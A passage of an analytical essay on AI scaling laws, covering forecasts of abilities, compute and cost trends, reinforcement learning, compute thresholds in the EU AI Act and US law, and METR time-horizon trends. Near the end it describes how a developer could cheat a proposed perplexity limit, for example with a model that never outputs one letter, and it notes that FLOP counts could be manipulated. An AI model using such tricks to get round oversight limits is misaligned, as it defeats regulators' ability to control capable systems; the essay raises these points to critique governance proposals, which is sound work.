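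These experiments show that a trend in small models may reverse in larger ones. The newest models tested date from early 2023, so the results cannot show what today's models get wrong.

### Forecasts that succeeded

Some forecasts of ability have worked. In the best-known one, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. OpenAI fitted a power law to the scores of smaller models, each trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training finished.

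It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is how often a model's code works. In the ten-step example, the logarithm of the success rate on the whole task is ten times the logarithm of the accuracy per step. It therefore changes as smoothly as the loss does, so a forecaster can extend the curve and convert the result back into a success rate.

OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. It published a chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The method succeeded across a much larger gap in compute than most academic studies attempt. However, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The method requires every smaller model to solve each problem at least occasionally, because scores of zero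 give no trend to extrapolate. It therefore could not forecast an ability that small models never show, which is the case that worries people most.

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. In its example, one of the winning tasks from the inverse-scaling contest, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Among smaller models, performance had worsened as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

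Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, make the best recent case that task scores are predictable. Working at Apple, they ran 130 training experiments and tested the models on 12 popular benchmarks. They skipped loss altogether and related accuracy directly to training compute:

-log Q = K/C^k

Q is accuracy, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is training compute. They fitted the constants K and k separately for each benchmark. The curve can start slowly, steepen and level off, so it can describe a rise that looks sudden. When they fitted it to smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times more compute, the average error was about 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a science quiz to 5.6 on grade-school math problems.

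These predictions are good, but they don't extrapolate far, and the largest runs used less than a tenth of Chinchilla's compute. Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because those results were too noisy. As with GPT-4, the forecast begins once a model has some of the ability.

Researchers in 2026 tried to get more information from the early stages of training. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaces overall loss with measures specific to each task and attempts forecasts across a roughly 18-fold increase in compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses a neural network to predict a model's scores for the rest of a training run from its scores during the first fifth and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for standard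 formulas that use average loss, even though the researchers gave those formulas the true future loss. Averaging the loss evidently discards information about what a model is learning.

Loss can predict performance even better within a narrow field. *Predict before you train* (2026) studied particle physics models that pick out interesting collisions from many ordinary ones. Across 141 pretrained models and two tasks, models with lower loss consistently performed better after further training. Physicists could therefore estimate how much compute they need to reach a given performance. But the paper warns that this does not show that loss alone predicts performance on new physics questions.

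### How often the predictions hold

A policymaker can't infer from successful examples how often to expect success. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how task scores relate to loss. When plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, scores rose in a straight line on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, changed direction, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

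Models improved on more than 39% of the tasks, because they also improved on some of the other 28, but along an S-shaped curve that is hard to extend from its flat beginning. The formula that Krajewski and colleagues used can fit such a curve, so a different method might predict performance on some of those 28 tasks. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may overcome the problem. They also drew their evidence from only two research projects, which may share unnoticed flaws.

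Their other findings are harder to attribute to the choice of formula. They compared ten tasks that both projects had used and found that small differences in set-up could change the shape of the trend. On a common-sense quiz, scores rose and fell in one project and followed a clean curve in the other, which had used a different number of answer choices. The choice of text for measuring loss also matters. On a test of answering questions in conversation, one set of training data looked better than another when they measured loss on ordinary web text and worse when they measured it on computer code, so a company could honestly publish either comparison.

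In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on a result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. The ability premise could then be true, in that loss would largely determine ability, at least for a fixed set of data. But it could still be a poor basis for a forecast, because people would be unable to say beforehand what ability a given loss will bring.

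Frontier models don't meet those conditions, because developers change their data between models and continue training after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this later training can shift task scores substantially without a change in pretraining compute. A prediction based on pretraining loss gives no estimate of how large that shift will be.

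### Single abilities and averages

Some sceptics conclude that the emergence of new abilities follows no law. They grant that larger models have so far brought new abilities, but argue that scaling laws describe only how well models predict text, which users hardly care about. No similar law, they argue, implies that new abilities will keep coming. If models can do only what their training data demonstrates, they might run out of new tasks to learn.

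The sceptics are right that the loss formula does not guarantee new abilities, but abilities do show some regularity. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* notes that scores averaged over many tasks follow smooth curves, even though single tasks improve, stall or decline. If 100 abilities each appear suddenly, but at different levels of loss spread over a wide range, the average score rises by about one point at a time. Similarly, an insurer can predict roughly how many of its customers will have an accident next year without knowing which ones.

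A smooth average is good evidence that models will keep improving for a while if their inputs keep growing. It is much weaker evidence about any particular ability, and legislation usually deals with particular abilities, such as helping to make a weapon. The average also depends on which tasks people choose to include. A collection of tasks that models are about to learn will show faster progress than a collection of tasks they have already mastered or cannot yet begin.

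The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, treats scaling laws as observed regularities, not guarantees. This is a fair description of the evidence on loss, but it overstates the evidence on most individual abilities, for which researchers have yet to establish a regularity that holds across set-ups.

### Dated forecasts and assurances of safety

This unpredictability is a strong reason to doubt forecasts that attach a year to a particular ability. Someone who predicts that models will be able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack by 2029 has to estimate both when loss will reach some level and whether a model at that level could carry out the attack. The first estimate may be good, but there is often no reliable curve for the second, and small models that always fail provide nothing to fit one to. Such a forecast should give a wide range of dates, extending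 both before and after the predicted year.

The difficulty of predicting new abilities from a falling loss counts just as much against promises that a dangerous ability will not appear. Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 attempts at a harmful ten-step task. If the model gets each step right 60% of the time, it has a better than even chance of failing every attempt, and the developer might report that it lacks the ability. If its successor gets each step right 90% of the time, it will succeed on about a third of attempts, which the developer could not have predicted from the first result, even though that result was accurate.

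The measurement objection has a practical use here. If the developer had scored each step separately, it would have seen 60% accuracy and had reason to worry about the next model. This works only when testers know the steps in advance and can test them one by one, which is easier for a familiar attack than for a new one.

Testers also have to consider how many attempts a user can make. A model with 70% accuracy per step completes the ten-step task less than 3% of the time, which looks like failure on most benchmarks. But over 100 independent attempts, it has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. If failed attempts have few consequences for the user, and the user can recognise a success, a model can be dangerous well before its average score is high.

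## Whether training compute will keep tracking ability, and the laws that assume it does

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss changes if the inputs to training grow. A forecast based on them must also assume that developers will keep increasing the computing power, text and money they put into training. So far they have, at a steeply rising cost. But by 2025 the best models were no longer always the ones with the largest training runs. This matters to legislators as well as forecasters, because several AI laws use training compute to determine which models need scrutiny.

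### Compute, money and electricity

*Trends in AI* (2026), a collection of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 850 times as much as Chinchilla.

Training costs have risen more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 a year, because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. The largest data centres now draw nearly a gigawatt, about as much power as a million American homes use. OpenAI's total capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

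In the Chinchilla example, halving the gap between a model's loss and the floor took a hundred times the compute. At fivefold growth a year, each halving takes just under three years, during which the cost of a training run rises about 36-fold. If compute only doubled each year, each halving would take more than six and a half years. Steady progress in loss depends on exponential growth in spending, so a modest slowdown in spending would delay the predicted progress by years.

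### What could slow the growth

Developers have increased training compute by using more chips, better chips and longer runs. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year, but that runs longer than about nine months aren't economically worthwhile. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

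The number of chips is a larger problem. Leading companies have been taking a growing share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of it at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will use about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry produces chips and data centres. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even allowing for better chips. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Three doublings would bring it to $8 trillion, which the industry could afford only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

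On its trends page, Epoch AI expects current rates to continue through 2030, but its analysis of companies' compute describes those rates as unsustainable unless the world changes fundamentally soon. Both are compatible with a few more years of rapid growth. A slowdown would not halt progress, because companies could keep adding chips at a constant rate and improving their methods.

Text is limited too. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites an estimate that the world's stock of text is about 300 trillion tokens, compared with about 15 trillion used to train leading models at the time. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a single run on the whole stock would train a model with 15 trillion parameters and take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, about 54 times Grok 4's compute. If compute grew fivefold a year from mid-2025, it would reach that level around the start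 of 2028, within the range of 2026 to 2032 that forecasters have given for running out of text. Developers would reach the limit sooner if they trained smaller models on more text, and later if they reused text or had models write new training material.

The quality of the text may matter as much as the quantity. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public datasets and model designs from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a tiny fraction of a frontier run, so the exact factors may not hold at larger scales. But if better data still reduces the compute needed at those scales, developers can get more out of a limited stock of text by choosing and cleaning it better.

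Investors' expectations are another weak point. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, warned that many of the people investing trillions expect advances to continue at the current pace, so an unforeseen obstacle could cause a financial crash. He considered such a stall possible but unlikely. As Fodor argued, disappointing research would also reduce the money for compute.

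### The price of accuracy

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that the power law itself makes scaling hopeless as a route to reliable AI. They compare it with computer simulation, where scientists know how quickly errors shrink as they use more compute. In Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a result from random samples, cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times the resources, which scientists already find demanding. For language models, Coveney and Succi take a generous exponent of 0.1 from the results of Kaplan and colleagues, so the same improvement takes 10^10 times the resources. With the exponent for compute, 0.05, it takes 10^20 times the resources.

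The arithmetic is right, but it treats loss as an error that could shrink to zero. Chinchilla's loss was about 1.94, and a tenth of that is 0.19, which no amount of compute could reach because it is far below the floor set by the unpredictability of text. A more sensible target is to cut only the avoidable part of the loss to a tenth. With the printed constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, and equal growth in parameters and data, that would take about five million times Chinchilla's compute, which is still daunting but far less than 10^20.

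Coveney and Succi concede that loss is not a proper measure of error. They note that a slightly wrong prediction of the next word often doesn't matter, especially in a chain of reasoning that the model can revise. They recommend having a language model propose ideas and other components evaluate them. Their calculation leaves out models trained to reason, though they doubt that systems built from language models can avoid the problem.

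Their argument is strongest against the hope that pretraining alone will make a model accurate enough for unsupervised scientific work. It is much weaker against the danger premise, since someone attacking a computer system can tolerate many failures. They don't claim that scaling has stopped working, and the exponents are still positive. They think whether scaling will hit a wall matters little compared with the cost of the improvements it brings.

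### The disappointing runs of 2024 and 2025

In late 2024 the press began to report that scaling was failing. Caputo recounts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all reportedly disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs, and some prominent researchers blamed a shortage of good training data.

OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm the reports. It cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, its predecessor. Coveney and Succi found that it wrote better and expressed more empathy, but brought no substantial improvement in mathematics or science. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believed that OpenAI thought it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. He told this to the publication Transformer for an article about the missing giant models, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

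GPT-5 followed in August. Each earlier generation had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have been hard anyway. Transformer reports You's estimate that such a run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

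OpenAI also had a cheaper way to improve its models. After pretraining, developers train a model further in stages known as post-training, which include reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. From about September 2024, companies used it on problems with checkable answers to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that this let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of ordinary post-training needs only $20 million of pretraining if the $2 million is spent on the new techniques.

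The change weakened the link between training compute and ability. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs were growing fivefold a year. A forecaster who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed much of the progress. It would also have been a mistake to conclude from GPT-4.5 that progress was over, as became clear within months.

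### Ord's analysis of the new gains

In October 2025, Toby Ord examined how far these techniques could go, using charts OpenAI had published for its first reasoning model, o1, and a successor, o3. The charts show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, at different amounts of reinforcement learning and inference compute.

For o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord estimated that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute. The chart for o3 supports this estimate, since the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

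Reinforcement learning is inefficient partly because it gives the model so little information. Each token in pretraining provides up to about 16 bits, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. In reinforcement learning, marking a whole answer right or wrong provides at most one bit, even if the model wrote thousands of tokens to reach it.

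The early gains were still cheap because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. The following table shows how each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning changes the total cost of training if pretraining stays the same.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining compute | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
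| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |

Grok 4 had apparently reached the third row by July 2025, and Ord thought other leading companies were not far behind. He concluded that one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning, but that gains would then no longer be possible with little extra compute. He roughly estimated that a gain the size of a step between GPT generations would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, which is infeasible. Further progress would have to come mainly from inference compute.

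His numbers are rough because OpenAI had removed the values from the compute axes of the o1 charts, the training curves cover a single mathematics competition, and he had to combine several estimates to compare reinforcement learning with pretraining. But the general pattern also has support from Microsoft AI (2026), which describes log-linear gains over many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning for its own reasoning model, meaning each multiplication of the training effort by a given factor adds about the same amount.

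Ord expected slower progress from compute as a result, but a year later the slowdown had not appeared. Epoch AI reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rose by a steady 14 points a year from September 2024 into the autumn of 2026, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. This rise doesn't show that Ord's ratios were wrong, because developers may have spent far more on reinforcement learning, found better methods, or gained from renewed pretraining.

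The shift to inference compute also changes the policy problem. A developer pays for training once and can then serve millions of users, while someone has to pay for inference every time a model works on a problem. If a dangerous task takes a hundred times the usual inference compute, few users will be able to afford it, but a government or a rich criminal group might. A tester with a small budget could then honestly report that a model lacks an ability that a wealthier user could get from it. An official who knows only how much compute went into training would have no warning, because the extra compute is used afterward.

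### The "wall" by late 2026

In November 2026 the press was still divided over whether scaling was hitting limits. On 10 November, Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, wrote that a long-running Stanford study of AI had found that it was. Twelve days later Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, discussed an OpenAI chart that suggested otherwise. The chart plots the loss of the company's models before post-training, measured on code they had not seen, from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model, and the loss was still falling. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find a remarkable acceleration in the last year or so of the chart.

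This is the best public evidence that pretraining kept working at one leading company. But the chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would still like to see it plotted against training compute. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better data or methods. The chart therefore supports the forecast that models will improve, but it doesn't confirm that they improve at the rate the formula gives. Loss on code may also fall faster than loss on other text if a company adds more code to its training data.

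Google had similar success with Gemini 3, whose strength The Information attributed to improvements in pretraining, where OpenAI had recently struggled. The failures of 2024 and 2025 thus look more like problems with particular companies, chip supplies and training recipes than evidence of a general limit.

In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus argues that scaling was never going to lead to AGI and has not done so. He quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who bets that researchers can find a new architecture that improves on today's as much as today's improved on the one before. In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, Marcus adds that Meta and xAI spent enormous sums on models that disappointed their own leaders. These two cases show that money is not sufficient, but they don't rule out that a better-run project would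 have gained something from the same compute.

Other well-known researchers share Marcus's doubts. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, both expect to need new ideas, but it finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Their view is compatible with a falling loss, because a method can keep improving without ever reaching human-level intelligence. But the falling loss counts against the view that the 2024 reports removed any need to hurry.

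### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. It rests on the assumption that more compute means more ability, and more ability means more risk. Legislators adopted this assumption when the link between compute and ability still looked firm.

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, above which the authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold if it has comparable abilities, and must keep the criteria up to date.

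In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26 operations as the threshold for reporting to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which used the same threshold but applied only if the training compute also cost more than $100 million. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, describe another category in the bill for models adapted from a covered model, with thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold and counts compute from later reinforcement learning towards it.

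The American figure of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the European figure of 10^25, but at fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs grow that much in less than a year and a half.

The rule C = 6ND shows which models fall on which side.

| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| The same, plus an equal amount of reinforcement learning | 1.26 × 10^25 | If the law counts it | No |
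| 70 billion parameters, 24 trillion tokens | 1.01 × 10^25 | Just | No |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

The first and last rows are easy. A developer can do the calculation before training starts, and the larger model is well over the European threshold. The second row is harder because reinforcement learning could make the smaller model much more capable, and its legal status would depend on what counts as training. Article 51 refers to the cumulative compute used for training. Caputo thinks officials might have to interpret that wording very broadly to cover the real source of a reasoning model's abilities. Inference compute fits the wording even less well, since most of it is used after the model's release.

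Another awkward case is a small model trained on text that a large model wrote. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should include the compute that trained the large one. The answer could move the small model across the threshold without changing what it can do.

### The dispute over thresholds

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. She doubts that anyone could, because researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Some known harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of private data, get worse as models grow, even at scales far below either threshold. No model in use in 2024 reached the American threshold. She sees the thresholds as precautions against future dangers and asks governments to say openly which dangers they have in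 mind. She also warns that vague rules for counting FLOP would encourage companies to manipulate the count.

She mainly argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes over time. Small models now regularly outperform much larger ones. Aya 23, for example, easily beat BLOOM with 4.5% as many parameters. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because a small model may have used a lot of compute in a long training run, and because they compare newer models with older ones. They don't show that compute makes no difference among models built at the same time with the same methods. But a law stays in force while methods improve, so the change over time is a serious problem for a fixed compute threshold.

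Patel and Han's results suggest how serious this problem could be. If their gains from data and model design multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute needed in 2019 for the same score. If that held at larger scales, six years of similar progress would let a developer match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using only about 2.3 × 10^23, far below the European threshold.

Caputo is more concerned that regulators will no longer be able to watch a few large companies and roughly predict what they will produce. If ability comes increasingly from reasoning techniques, more companies may be able to build powerful models, and regulators will have to decide which ones to examine. He expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only clear cutoff regulators have. He recommends more transparency from developers, more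 expertise in government, and attention to other inputs, including data, inference compute and new algorithms.

Pistillo and colleagues, among them the compute researcher Lennart Heim, agree that compute is an imprecise measure of harm and that better algorithms could reduce how much of it a dangerous model needs. But they defend the threshold as a first filter that triggers closer examination, and they want governments to update it. Compute suits this purpose because developers can't train without it, can estimate it in advance and can prove afterwards how much they used. The filter also spares universities and small companies, because large runs are expensive. A test of dangerous abilities measures something closer to the risk, but someone first has to decide which of the many thousands of models to test.

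I find no contradiction between most of Hooker's evidence and this defence.

Her evidence shows that a model below the threshold can be risky, while they claim only that models above it should be examined. The difference matters when officials treat the threshold as proof that every model below it is safe.

Updating the number is hard because a fixed threshold becomes too low for some models and too high for others. As training runs grow, it catches more models, including some that have become ordinary. Longterm Wiki, an online reference that compiles other people's figures, reports more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. As methods improve, the threshold also misses smaller models that are as capable as those it was meant to catch. Raising it reduces the first problem but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse.

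Hooker proposes a threshold that moves automatically to a set percentile of the models released each year, and an index that combines several measures of risk. The threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But it would select the top few per cent even in a year when every model was harmless, and it could miss a dangerous model if many others were larger. The index handles these cases better, but it requires the tests that a simple filter is supposed to limit to a few models.

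In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators choose compute and model size because these are easy to measure, although they reveal little about the harms that arise when people use a model for hiring, legal work or children's stories. They recommend relying much less on technical measures of any kind and regulating uses and effects instead. That seems right for those examples, since an employer or a law firm is easy to find and hold responsible. It works less well when someone secretly uses a model to develop a weapon, because the model's developer may be the only party that regulators can reach in time.

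When OpenAI published its chart of falling loss, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a quantity calculated directly from the loss, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Such a limit would account for better data and algorithms, which a compute threshold ignores. But a developer can't know a model's exact loss before training it. Pachocki acknowledged that companies' figures are hard to compare and that the limit would miss progress made after pretraining.

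Larsen and colleagues support a limit on perplexity as one part of a broader agreement, but they show how easily a company could cheat. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one without access to the training data and code. Larsen and colleagues also think existing pretrained models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the limit would come too late to prevent it.

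## Extrapolating measured performance instead of loss

Recent arguments for urgency mostly extrapolate measured performance on tasks instead of loss. They fit a trend line to that performance over calendar time and extend it, so forecasters do not have to guess how loss translates into ability. The trend also reflects gains from reinforcement learning and inference compute, and extending it gives dates, which a scaling law does not.

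But a trend line has weaker support than a scaling law, because it doesn't include the causes of progress. An experimenter can test a scaling law by training a larger model, or using more text, and checking whether loss falls as the formula predicts. A trend line relates performance to the date, which nobody can vary in an experiment. Models improved because developers spent more, bought more chips and found better data and methods. Extending the line assumes, without stating it, that these inputs will go on having the same combined effect. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold once runs stop getting longer, the line can't be used to work out how much that would slow progress.

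### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend line comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The calculation has four steps:

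1. Researchers assemble tasks that take people anything from a few seconds to many hours. Most involve software, with some in cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning.
2. People with the relevant expertise do the tasks, and the time they need becomes the task's length.
3. The model attempts the tasks repeatedly, and a program scores each attempt.
4. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the results and read off the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

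The curve has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model has a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a b of about 0.58. The curve then gives the model roughly a 70% chance on a one-hour task and a little over 20% on a 40-hour task. So a model with a five-hour horizon can fail at shorter tasks and succeed at longer ones. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, points out that the horizon is also not the time a model can work unattended.

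The gap between the two horizons matters to anyone who needs reliable work. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple model in which an AI agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in human time. The success rate would then halve each time the task grew by the length of the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, more than three times the measured figure. Opus 4.5 failed at short tasks much more often than its record on long ones would suggest. Its 50% horizon looked like a record, but at 80% success it was about level with older models, according to The Decoder.

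The human times are also less reliable than "measured" implies. A review of the METR paper at emptysqua.re notes that people had a limit of eight hours while the models had none, and that METR counted only the times of people who persisted and succeeded. That probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical engineer, which would understate the models' horizons. The choice of tasks has the opposite effect. Ord observes that a program could score all of them automatically, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Still, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique that reanalyses METR's data, finds that human time tracks difficulty for AI fairly well, apart from a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

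### From 12 hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that if the trend continued and the results carried over to real software work, AI systems would be able to automate many month-long tasks within five years. Many readers took this to mean AGI in five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* calls this a misinterpretation because the study provides little information about AGI.

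In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks. The doubling time depended heavily on the starting year of the fit: 196.5 days for all models since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023, and 88.6 days since 2024.

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A working month is 167 hours, which is 13.9 times as long, so reaching it from there requires about 3.8 doublings. That would take 337 days (about 11 months) at 88.6 days per doubling, or 747 days (a little over two years) at 196.5 days per doubling. The next table gives the same calculation for a working week and a working year.

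| Models in the fit | Doubling time | 40 hours | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | January 2027 | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | September 2026 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | July 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 |

Suppose a legislature began work on a law in February 2026 and needed two years to bring it into force. If the law had to be ready by the time models reached month-long tasks, it would arrive just in time under the first row's projection and about 13 months late under the third's. The two projections differ only in the fitting window the forecaster chose.

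The long window includes years before reasoning models existed, when developers worked quite differently, which is a reason to prefer the short one. But the short one rests on few models and may reflect easy early gains from reinforcement learning, which Ord expected to run out. METR gives a margin of error for only one of the three new doubling times, the one since 2023, and it runs from 107 to 161 days.

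Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR revised its task set, the estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. Later data made little difference. Poleg's *Old/New* lists METR's fit as about 129 days since 2023 and 188 over all years.

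The starting point is uncertain too. METR's revised estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. That interval spans 2.1 doublings, or six months at the fast rate and more than a year at the slow one. If the forecast requires 80% success instead of 50%, and the gap between the two horizons stays as wide as it was for Opus 4.5, month-long tasks arrive 3.4 doublings later, in late 2027 at the fast rate and at the end of 2029 at the slow one.

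METR's tasks can't show which line is right because too few of them are long. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Its fitting rule, which *The Customer Is the Builder* follows, excludes any model with a horizon above 16 hours. Starting from 12 hours, a new model would pass that limit within 37 days on the fast line and 82 days on the slow one. The July and September 2026 dates in the table have passed, but METR's tasks are too short to show whether any model had a 40-hour horizon by then.

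### The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's look inside Anthropic

Forecasters can avoid this ceiling by using a composite score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that the index lets people compare the general ability of different models. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability from all the scores, and adding harder benchmarks can extend the scale upwards. The points have no natural meaning, so a change in the rate of growth is easier to interpret than the score itself.

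Even the estimated rate of progress depends on how the analyst prepares the data. If developers start releasing models more often, a chart of record scores can show faster progress for that reason alone. Epoch AI repeats its test for acceleration with four versions of the data, including one that fills in the days between releases, and reports that its main conclusions hold in all four.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes models it has not released. METR used that version in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

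Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but thought other causes had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025.

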